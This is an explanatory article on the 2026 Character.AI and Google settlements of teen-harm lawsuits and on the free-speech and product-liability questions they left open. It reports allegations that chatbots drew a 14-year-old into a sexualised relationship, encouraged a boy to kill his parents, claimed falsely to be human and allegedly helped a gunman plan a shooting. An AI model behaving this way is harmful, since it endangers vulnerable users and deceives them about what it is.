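# The January 2026 Character.AI and Google settlements with Megan Garcia and other families

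## The lawsuits and what was agreed in January 2026

In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits in which families from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York blamed the company's chatbots for harm to their children. The best known was Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The parties did not disclose the terms. No case went to trial, so the courts did not finally decide whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, or whether a chatbot app is a product whose maker can be liable for its defects.

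The January agreement was a settlement in principle, meaning the parties agreed to end the cases on outlined terms before writing and signing the final contracts. The paperwork took much longer than they first planned, and for several of the families, no reported filing shows that it was finished. News reports often described the cases as simply settled, which is roughly what the parties intended.

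### Character.AI and its ties to Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI (legally Character Technologies, Inc.) in November 2021. People use its app to chat with "Characters", bots that imitate real or fictional people, most of them created by other users. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars, although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Around the time of the settlements, more than 20 million people used it each month, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

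The families' lawyers argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed Character.AI's underlying technology while at Google, where they worked on a conversational model called LaMDA, and that the two left in 2021 because Google refused to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Dupré reported that dozens of other employees went with them, though she dates the move to September. By January 2026, Shazeer was co-leading work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI.

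Google licensed technology and hired people from Character.AI but did not buy the company, which carried on as a separate business with its own management. Google relied on this separation in its defence. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models and had not used them in its own products. The families saw the same history as evidence that Google had helped make the product that hurt their children.

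### Garcia's suit

Garcia, a lawyer, sued in October 2024 in the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm that sues technology companies on behalf of users, and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the case for her. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that she was the first person in the country to file a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide.

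Garcia's son began using the app in April 2023 and died in February 2024, the date given in AP's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Legal Newsline places the death in 2023, which does not fit Garcia's testimony. Garcia alleged that a chatbot modelled on a television character drew him into a sexualised relationship and that he withdrew from his family as he came to depend on it. She also alleged that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Much of her complaint was about design and marketing. She said the company knew its app was dangerous to a significant number of minors and targeted young users anyway, and that the app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

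The legal claims were many, as they usually are at the start of an American injury suit, where plaintiffs plead every theory that might survive. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, a tracker page for the case, lists the main ones:

- Strict product liability, which is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the maker was careless.
- Negligence, which does require proof of carelessness, and negligence per se, where breaking a safety law takes the place of that proof.
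- Wrongful death and survivorship. The first compensates a family for its loss, and the second carries on claims that the dead person could have brought.
- Loss of filial consortium, meaning the loss of a child's companionship.
- Unjust enrichment, a claim to money that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep.
- Violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress.

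By 2026 the plaintiffs were Garcia and Sewell Setzer Jr., who sued for themselves and as representatives of the boy's estate. The defendants were Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. *Order* (2026), a June 11 ruling on lawyers' fees by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, lists these parties in its caption and is the most reliable public source for the later history of the case.

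Character Technologies was a defendant because it made and ran the app. Garcia called Google a co-creator of the app, and told the Senate that Google had knowingly aided its development and now held licensing rights to the technology. The case against the founders personally was less certain. In August 2025, Shazeer asked the court to dismiss certain claims, arguing that he had never done business in Florida and so could not be sued there as an individual. Garcia answered that Shazeer controlled the company so completely that it was his alter ego. Under the alter ego doctrine, a court can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows no ruling between her argument in December 2025 and the settlement.

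In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a case early, which a judge decides as if the facts alleged in the complaint were true. The case settled before any court decided whether a chatbot caused this death.

### The four other suits

Next, in December 2024, two minors and their parents sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They alleged that the app had exposed the children to hypersexualised and violent content, and that a character had encouraged one of them to kill his parents for limiting his screen time, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. That boy was 17, and Nolan adds that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself. One child's claims were on hold until October 2025 because Character.AI's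 terms contained an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A magistrate judge lifted the hold after an arbitrator found that the clause did not cover those claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

Three more families sued on September 15, 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One Colorado case, *Montoya v. Character Technologies*, was a wrongful death suit in Denver over Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide. eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* names her, and The Washington Post (2026) lists a Denver wrongful death claim among the settling cases. The other two suits concerned a child's suicide attempt and a child's exposure to sexually explicit material, but Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* does not specify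 which suit involved which harm. The New York case is probably the one listed in Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, dated September 16.

These three cases were less than four months old when the parties settled, and the Texas case had only just come out of arbitration. Garcia's case was the furthest along. The families in the newer suits therefore settled based on a legal position that had been argued mostly in her case, to the extent it had been argued at all.

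### The January filings

The first public sign of a settlement came on January 6, 2026, when the parties in the Texas case filed a joint motion to stay, or pause, the case. *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they announced a settlement they said would likely provide a global resolution to similar cases. A global resolution is a single deal that covers many suits. Defendants facing a series of related claims often seek one because settling with one family doesn't resolve the other families' claims.

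On January 7 the parties in Florida notified Judge Conway that they had reached a settlement in principle through mediation. Parties in Colorado and New York filed similar papers. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) also lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the defendants likely to settle. The June 2026 caption of Garcia's case does not include Alphabet, so the difference may come from the other suits or from an earlier stage of hers.

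In Florida, the parties asked for a 90-day stay, which would have kept the case open while they drafted the final contract. (MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes motions to stay in all four states.) Judge Conway instead dismissed the case and closed it the same day. The dismissal gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

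For the families the practical difference was probably small, since either route gave them three months and a way to return to court if the deal fell apart. For the law it mattered a little more. A dismissed case has no pending motions, so questions such as whether Shazeer could be sued in Florida went away unanswered. The order also explains why some accounts call the case over in January while others go on calling the settlement pending for months afterwards. Both descriptions are accurate. (The year sometimes goes wrong too: Dupré writes in October 2026 that Garcia's suit settled "last year", but the court's own record gives January 7, 2026.)

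About a week after the filings, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement, which Legal Newsline printed. They announced a "comprehensive settlement in principle of all claims" in the families' suits against Character.AI "and others" over alleged injuries to minors. They said the families would continue their education and advocacy work on AI safety. They also praised Character.AI for "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety over the past year and said the company would push the rest of the industry towards similar standards. The tone was friendly, although four months earlier Garcia had accused the company before the Senate of reckless disregard for children's safety. Google did not join the statement and did not respond when Duffy asked for comment.

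### What is public about the terms

AP found no specific terms in any of the documents filed that week. The total is not public, nor is the amount for each family or how the four defendants divided the cost. That division matters a lot to anyone trying to read the settlements as a signal about AI liability. The public filings don't show whether Google paid most of the money, which would suggest that a very rich company judged its exposure to a startup's product to be real, or paid little or nothing and was simply included in the release, which would look much more ordinary.

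There is also no public list of promised changes in conduct. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The joint statement refers to steps the company had taken over the previous year, which is consistent with these changes. The company may have promised the families more in private. It is unclear whether a family could enforce in court the company's public statement that it would continue to "champion these efforts".

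Nolan reported that the filings contain no admission of liability. The confidential contract could contain one, but that would be unusual, since avoiding an admission is one of the main reasons defendants settle.

The settlement also ended a process that might have made more evidence public. Garcia told the Senate that Character Technologies had claimed some of her son's messages as confidential trade secrets, so her lawyers had reviewed them but she had not been allowed to. A trial would have forced some decision about those messages.

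### Why a judge must approve a child's settlement

Adults who sue for themselves can generally settle on whatever terms they like, but a minor lacks the legal capacity to make a binding settlement. A parent or guardian therefore agrees on the child's behalf, and a judge then reviews the deal to protect the child's interests, a step called minor settlement approval.

A judge reviews a child's settlement because the adult's interests and the child's can conflict, even in a loving family. A parent often has their own claim in the same suit, and a fixed sum has to cover both. The parent may need money now, while the child's costs, such as therapy, might continue for years. The lawyers' fee comes from the same sum. The settlement also permanently ends the child's claim before the child is old enough to have a view about it. Rules differ from state to state, but a judge will typically ask whether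 the amount is fair given the strength of the case, whether the fee is reasonable, and who will hold the money until the child turns 18. Defendants want the approval too, because without it a child might later disown the release and sue again.

AP reported in January that judges still had to approve the settlements, but it did not distinguish among the families. The requirement most clearly applies to the suits over living children. In Garcia's case and in *Montoya*, the child had died, and the claims belonged to the parents and the estate. The rules on court approval are different for those claims and depend on who else has a stake in the recovery.

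### From agreement to signature

On February 12, 2026, before the Florida parties had finished their paperwork, an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, filed a notice of charging lien in Garcia's case. A charging lien is a lawyer's claim to be paid out of the client's recovery in the suit. Newsome Law said that one of its salaried lawyers had begun work on the case around January 31, 2025, and had signed an agreement with the plaintiffs in February 2025 that entitled their lawyers jointly to a percentage of any verdict or settlement. Law360 reported that the firm also complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal. Garcia, Setzer Jr. and Normand PLLC, one of the firms representing them, asked the court to strike the notice.

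On February 23 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave Newsome Law one day to file primary documents, "not argument", to support both statements. The firm's own records undercut its account, showing that the lawyer had joined Newsome Law on April 1, 2025, after working for a related firm that has since been dissolved. Newsome Law never produced a signed agreement, only an unsigned draft. It argued instead that the two firms had the same majority owner and that an implied contract was enough. On June 11 the court struck the lien and called the firm's account of the agreement "demonstrably untrue".

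The dispute has no bearing on AI law, but it put on record that the plaintiffs expected money and that their lawyers were working for a percentage of it. Ferraro Law, which represented the plaintiffs' lawyers in the dispute and so is not a neutral source, writes that the lien arrived while the parties were still finalising the settlement. The court had the fee documents filed under seal, so neither the percentage nor the sum became public.

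Counted from January 7, the 90 days ran out on April 7. According to a footnote in the same June order, the court granted the parties' request on April 10 for more time to seek a final order or to reopen the case. The footnote gives no new deadline.

The next reported step came on July 31, nearly seven months after the Texas motion, when Character Technologies and Google told the Colorado judges that they had signed settlement agreements and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex, in *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). "Minor" here means a child. Only one of the two Colorado suits seems to involve a living child, which would explain why the phrase is singular.

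That notice, which covers only Colorado, is the last reported filing on the settlements, though a judge could have approved the Colorado deal since then without press coverage. The Florida, Texas and New York cases have the agreement in principle, and Florida also has the extension, but no signed settlement has been reported in any of the three states. There is also no public record of a payment to any of the families before Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, the date given in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

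## The free-speech question: whether a chatbot's output is protected

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because the chatbots' messages were speech that users had a right to receive. Accepting this argument would have ended the case, but in May 2025 Judge Conway let it continue without deciding whether the messages were protected speech.

### Why the answer could decide a case

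The First Amendment applies to private injury suits because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using state power to penalise them. If a chatbot's text is protected speech, a plaintiff who blames the text itself for an injury usually has to fit it into one of a few exceptions, such as defamation. For self-harm or violence, the nearest exception is incitement, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) as speech that is intended to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a chatbot company wanted a user to come to harm. Suicide is also generally not a crime in the United States, so it may not count as "lawless action".

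Character Technologies could point to many earlier cases. According to Courthouse News, it cited failed suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group that supported the company's request for an appeal, also cited *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a federal court in Florida refused to hold broadcasters liable for a boy's alleged addiction to television violence. Judges in these cases worried that publishers who had to protect their most vulnerable readers or viewers would put out only the blandest material.

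A win for the defendants on speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's whole case. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, and a company can add an age check without changing what its chatbots write. Judge Conway drew a similar line when she ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned its design. FIRE distrusts this distinction. It cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, a 2025 case about video games, in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected the argument that the makers could have fixed the addictive features without touching the content. That reasoning is more persuasive for features that shape the conversation itself, such as a bot repeatedly claiming to be human, than for age checks.

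### What Judge Conway ruled

The May 2025 order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida addresses the speech question in two steps, and Garcia lost the first. She argued that Character Technologies could not rely on its users' rights, since parties to a lawsuit can normally assert only their own. Judge Conway disagreed. Courts have long let sellers assert their customers' rights, as in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), where a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy beer at an age when women could. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit sought to restrict what it could offer its users.

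Next, the company had to show that its users were receiving speech. Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next.) The defendants had compared the Characters to video game characters and to people talking on social media. Judge Conway said they had to explain *how* a chatbot resembles those things, since courts protect them for particular reasons, mainly that they express ideas.

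She then turned to a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if people write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She was less sure that this holds when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case "at this stage of the litigation", so she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech.

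She did not rule out that the output is speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, with no evidence before her, and she cited another Florida case in which a judge had declined to dismiss claims so early when the law was unsettled. The defendants could have raised the defence again once both sides had gathered evidence. She also did not say how much protection the output would get if it were speech, or whether any exception would apply.

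People on both sides have described the ruling as broader than it was. The court declined to dismiss the case on the argument that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot sends to users. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says the court rejected that argument, which is true only in that limited sense. Part of FIRE's brief discusses the consequences of "holding that LLM output is not speech", though the judge had not held that.

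### The case for protection

The defendants' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that a chatbot's output does the same. He does not think it matters that the user steers the conversation, because the *Brown* Court compared interactive games to children's books in which the reader chooses the plot. FIRE adds that the main bot in Garcia's case imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Fan fiction about that character would clearly be protected, and so would a conversation with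 an actor dressed as her.

The comparison is difficult because people at a game studio typically write the characters' lines, but nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Garcia's son received. The best reply is in the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital-rights groups that took no position on who should win. They start with ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He wrote its rules but could not have known everything it would say, since its replies depended on what users typed and often quoted them. Developers of modern chatbots also shape their output by choosing the training text, writing rules for the model's behaviour, paying people to rate its answers and giving it standing instructions. The groups also cite *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case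 about cable companies' choice of channels, to argue that a company can have a speech interest in material it does not fully control.

I expect this argument to work better for some outputs than for others. The two groups give the example of X's chatbot, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions because programmers had told it to stress that message. That output plainly carried a human's message. A company that rewards warm answers over cold ones has made a choice about tone, but that choice is only loosely connected to any particular sentence in a teenager's chat.

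The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's words as its own expression, the harder it is for the company to disown them when they cause harm. Garcia had the reverse problem because, as FIRE pointed out, her complaint described the bot's messages as the defendants' words and "what they said to Sewell", while her lawyers argued that the same messages were not speech.

The listeners' rights argument avoids much of this trouble. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Justice William Brennan wrote separately that the Court did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send it, because Americans had a right to receive it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say the same reasoning covers chatbots, whether or not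 the producer of the information has rights of its own. Calvert found it odd that Judge Conway accepted that the case was about users' rights to receive speech, but then relied in her order on Barrett's worries about platforms' editorial choices.

That criticism seems fair, but it does not settle the question. Human beings wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, so nobody doubted that it was speech. If people have a First Amendment right to any information they ask for, that right would seem to cover the spoken directions from a car's navigation system, and a court might hesitate to go that far. Still, the objection that a machine lacks intent weakens this argument less than it weakens the others.

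FIRE also asks whether, if AI output is not speech, the government could ban chatbots from criticising officials or order them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their history answers. These examples make it hard to defend a rule that *no* AI output is ever speech. They are less relevant to a suit over harm to one child, because a court could strike down political censorship of chatbots and still allow some injury claims. The two digital-rights groups allow for this, writing that recognising chatbot output as speech would not settle how strictly courts should review limits on it, or mean that chatbots could never give rise to liability.

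FIRE's last argument is that people are already suing AI companies for defamation, and only speech can be defamatory. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit on May 19, 2025, two days before Judge Conway's order. But FIRE is relying on what other courts have assumed without deciding, which is weak authority. It also cites a federal ruling in California against a law on election deepfakes, a case in which people were using AI as a tool to express themselves.

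### The case against protection

Garcia mainly argued that a chatbot means nothing by what it writes. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes her lawyers, who called the bots "machines without sentience or cognition" and said the company had to show an intention behind the words. Character Technologies replied that the output was "pure speech", so no one had to prove that it carried a particular message.

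Judge Conway partly agreed with the company. She accepted that Garcia's test, which asks about intent, came from cases about whether conduct such as flag burning is protected. But she reasoned that courts use that test to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, so speech itself must be expressive too. She therefore thought the defendants still had to explain what made the chatbot's words expressive. FIRE thought the answer was obvious, since the bot arranged words into messages that a reader could understand. If that is enough, the defendants win easily. If someone has to be expressing something, the defendants need evidence about how the developers and users shaped the text.

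Barrett's concurrence supports Garcia only modestly. FIRE notes that no other justice joined it and that Barrett said only that the First Amendment analysis "might" be different for AI. Calvert adds that Barrett was writing about AI that sorts other people's posts, whereas Character.AI produces new text. FIRE also argues that developers do not really give up control to a model, because they train it to respond as they want. These objections still leave open Barrett's question of whose expressive choice a sentence reflects when no human chose it.

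The comparison with *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983) has had too much attention. The owners of Blackie, a talking cat, collected money from people who came to hear him and objected to paying for a business licence. The federal appeals court remarked in a footnote that a cat is not a "person" with rights under the Bill of Rights. Judge Conway cited that remark in a footnote and said the same of Character.AI. FIRE correctly replied that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, since the defendants were relying on the rights of its users.

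Three youth organisations, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, filed a brief supporting Garcia before the April 2025 hearing. Students at the University of Colorado's technology law clinic drafted it, and one of them, Grigic, summarises it in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The organisations argued that LLM output comes from statistical methods applied to training data, with no human intent or expressive purpose behind it. They also compared the issue to copyright, which does not protect material without a human author.

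The copyright analogy is weaker than it looks, because copyright gives an author control over copying, while the First Amendment also protects readers. Plenty of protected speech, such as a list of bare facts, has no copyright. The organisations' third argument was more modest. They said a court could not answer the free-speech question without evidence, so dismissal would be premature. Judge Conway decided something close to this.

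According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia also argued that even if the output was speech, the protection did not extend to harmful output of this kind. *Brown* is a serious obstacle to that argument because the Supreme Court refused in that case to create a new exception for violent material aimed at children. Her argument would have been stronger for the sexual content, where the Court has long given states more room to protect minors. One of the claims that survived the motion to dismiss relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16.

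### Why no appeals court ruled

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally has to wait until the case ends to appeal. The exception is an interlocutory appeal, which is made while the case is still going on and usually needs permission. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, explains that the trial judge can grant permission if the ruling depends on a controlling and debatable question of law whose answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the speech question. Google asked to appeal a different question, whether it could be liable for aiding Character Technologies, and two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported its request.

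FIRE and the two digital-rights groups submitted their briefs on June 23, 2025. FIRE mainly argued that early rulings on a new technology tend to last, citing a 1997 appeals court decision on websites' immunity for what their users post, which hundreds of courts later followed. In a short docket order, Judge Conway denied four motions to file the outside briefs, calling such briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025).

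The family also opposed an appeal, arguing that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to move this case forward (*Family*, Mealey's, 2025). The judge refused permission in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and that the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida's federal courts, would have to examine the plaintiffs' factual allegations.

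The first reason seems sound if some of Garcia's claims did not depend on what the chatbots wrote. The second is more debatable. FIRE had called the issue a "pure, abstract" question of law, and whether an LLM's output can ever be speech may well be one. But the order concerned one app, and a court would probably want to know how much the app's developers and users contributed to the text.

The defendants could have appealed after a final judgment, but the settlement ended the case before there was one. A settlement does not by itself cancel earlier rulings. Parties sometimes ask a judge to vacate, or withdraw, a ruling as part of a deal, but press accounts of this settlement mention no such request, so the May 2025 order presumably still stands. The order is not binding precedent, so other judges can adopt its reasoning or ignore it.

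### The Florida State University suit

OpenAI now faces the question in another Florida federal case. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. She also alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a planned attack (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). The accused man, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit against OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

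In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, she answered that the company could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

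Her case differs from Garcia's in ways that could matter. A mass shooting meets the incitement test's requirement of lawless action, but she would still have to show intent and imminence. She may do better arguing that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly helping someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI says it did not know what was planned. A free-speech defence fits less well against the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, because that claim concerns the company's failure to act rather than anything ChatGPT wrote.

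The judge in that case does not have to follow Judge Conway's ruling. Unless the case also settles, the losing side could eventually appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, which never heard Garcia's case.

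## The product question: whether a chatbot app is a product and who answers for it

Judge Conway left the speech question open but partly answered the product question in the same order, ruling that Character.AI's app is a product for claims about how the company designed it. That let Garcia's strict liability claims go ahead and helped keep Google in the case, because the makers of a product's parts can also be liable.

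### What turns on the word "product"

Strict liability applies only to products. People injured by a service usually have to prove that the provider was careless, and people who blame an idea in a book or film usually have no claim. Software companies have long said that they provide a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), of the law firm Hollingsworth, call this the prevailing theory, but they describe a shift towards treating software as a product.

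A plaintiff can still have a case if a court decides that a chatbot app is not a product. In litigation over social media, a California state court held that the platforms were not "products" but let negligence claims proceed. In many states, strict liability and negligence claims are also more similar than they sound, because a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to show that a safer design was possible. The main advantages of strict liability are that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what the company knew and can hold other companies in the supply chain liable.

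### Where Judge Conway drew the line

Florida takes its strict liability rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The Restatement gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. In the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), for example, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that blamed the ideas in video games and films for a school shooting.

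Courts distinguish ideas from the thing that delivers them. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge held that a ride-hailing app was a product because the plaintiff alleged that the app had distracted a driver and did not object to any idea in it. Judge Conway applied the same distinction, concluding that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

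Her Florida authorities were weak precedent. *Brookes* is a trial court decision, and the other opinion she quoted, in a case about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation to a district judge, who had not adopted it before the parties ended the case.

Garcia's complaint included allegations about both the app's design and the ideas expressed in it. The table shows how Judge Conway classified the main allegations and what the company would have had to change to address each one.

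| Allegation | Possible fix | Judge Conway's category |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not confirm users' ages | An age check | Design |
| The app had no reporting mechanism | A reporting tool | Design |
| Users could not exclude indecent content | A filter that blocks some messages | Design |
| Characters used human mannerisms | Training or instructions that make the bots write differently | Design |
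| Some conversations were sexual | Different messages | Content |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Different messages | Content |

Age checks and reporting tools are easy to classify. A filter is harder, since someone has to decide which messages are indecent.

The human mannerisms are the hardest to classify as design or speech. Garcia complained about the moving dots that appear while a Character seems to be typing, which are plainly part of the interface. But she also complained about the Characters' words: they stutter and write "Uhm", and many falsely insist they are real people when users ask. Judge Conway still treated that false statement as a matter of design when she let Garcia's claim under Florida's unfair trade practices law proceed.

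A court could defend that choice by asking whether the plaintiff objects to one message or to a tendency the company built into its bots generally. A design defect is present in every copy of a product, so the term suits a habit of claiming to be human much better than a single remark in one chat. But the same test would cover a political bias if a company trained its bots to favour one party, and few judges would want juries to award damages for that.

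Judge Conway also wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". As a general test, this would be far too broad, because any app's messages are possible only because of its design, so every claim about content would also count as a claim about design. Her actual conclusion is narrower and easier for later courts to use.

### Whether design claims are really about words

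The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, sets out the plaintiffs' view in its *Litigation Case Study*. It calls the bots' human-like manner the app's most prominent design feature and notes that the company advertised "AI that feels alive". On this view, Character Technologies chose to make its bots feel like companions, and that choice made the app unsafe for ordinary users and especially for children. In *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), the Tech Justice Law Project goes further and says the core issue is whether the language model itself is a defective product. Judge Conway's conclusion about products mentions only the app, although elsewhere in the order she accepted the model's human-like manner as an alleged defect.

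The defendants replied that all of these claims were really about speech. In another article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert writes that a "mountain" of precedent supports them. A missing age check hurts nobody by itself, and Garcia would have had no case if the messages had been harmless. Legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like hers may offer plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thinks such suits might destroy the AI industry.

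Product law often holds a maker liable for failing to guard against a danger that comes from somewhere else. A carmaker can be liable for leaving out seat belts even if another driver caused the crash. An age check would be a similar safeguard, keeping children out of conversations that adults could still have. The comparison is much weaker for the bots' human-like manner, which the company could change only by changing what the bots write.

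Judge Conway said Garcia's complaint contained allegations about both the chatbot's architecture and its individual messages. She did not explain how a jury should separate them, though the jurors would have read the whole conversation as evidence and then had to award damages only for the design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, overstates the ruling when it reports that the court found the claims to be about the architecture and not the messages.

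### Google as component maker and aider

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Judge Conway let Garcia proceed on both of her theories for holding Google liable even if that was true.

The first was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a parts maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially helped build the part into the finished product and the combination was defective. Judge Conway said it would not be enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without the specialised chips in Google's cloud.

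The claim about the model's origin fits the usual idea of a component. The claim about the cloud is weaker. Computing power doesn't make a bot act human, and if renting it out counted as helping to design the app, cloud companies could face claims over many of their customers' products.

The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. It isn't enough that Google should have known. Garcia pointed to internal research in which Google employees warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. Judge Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

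On substantial help, she distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an attack by ISIS, which had used their sites as anyone could. Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

The weak point at trial would probably have been proving what Google knew. Its researchers were writing about LaMDA, and warning about one model is not the same as knowing what another company's app was doing to children years later. Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), and the judge later refused its request for an immediate appeal.

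### The founders' challenge to being sued in Florida

Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules for suing people from other states did not cover Shazeer and De Freitas. She relied entirely on the alter ego doctrine, which requires that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and caused the injury through that misuse.

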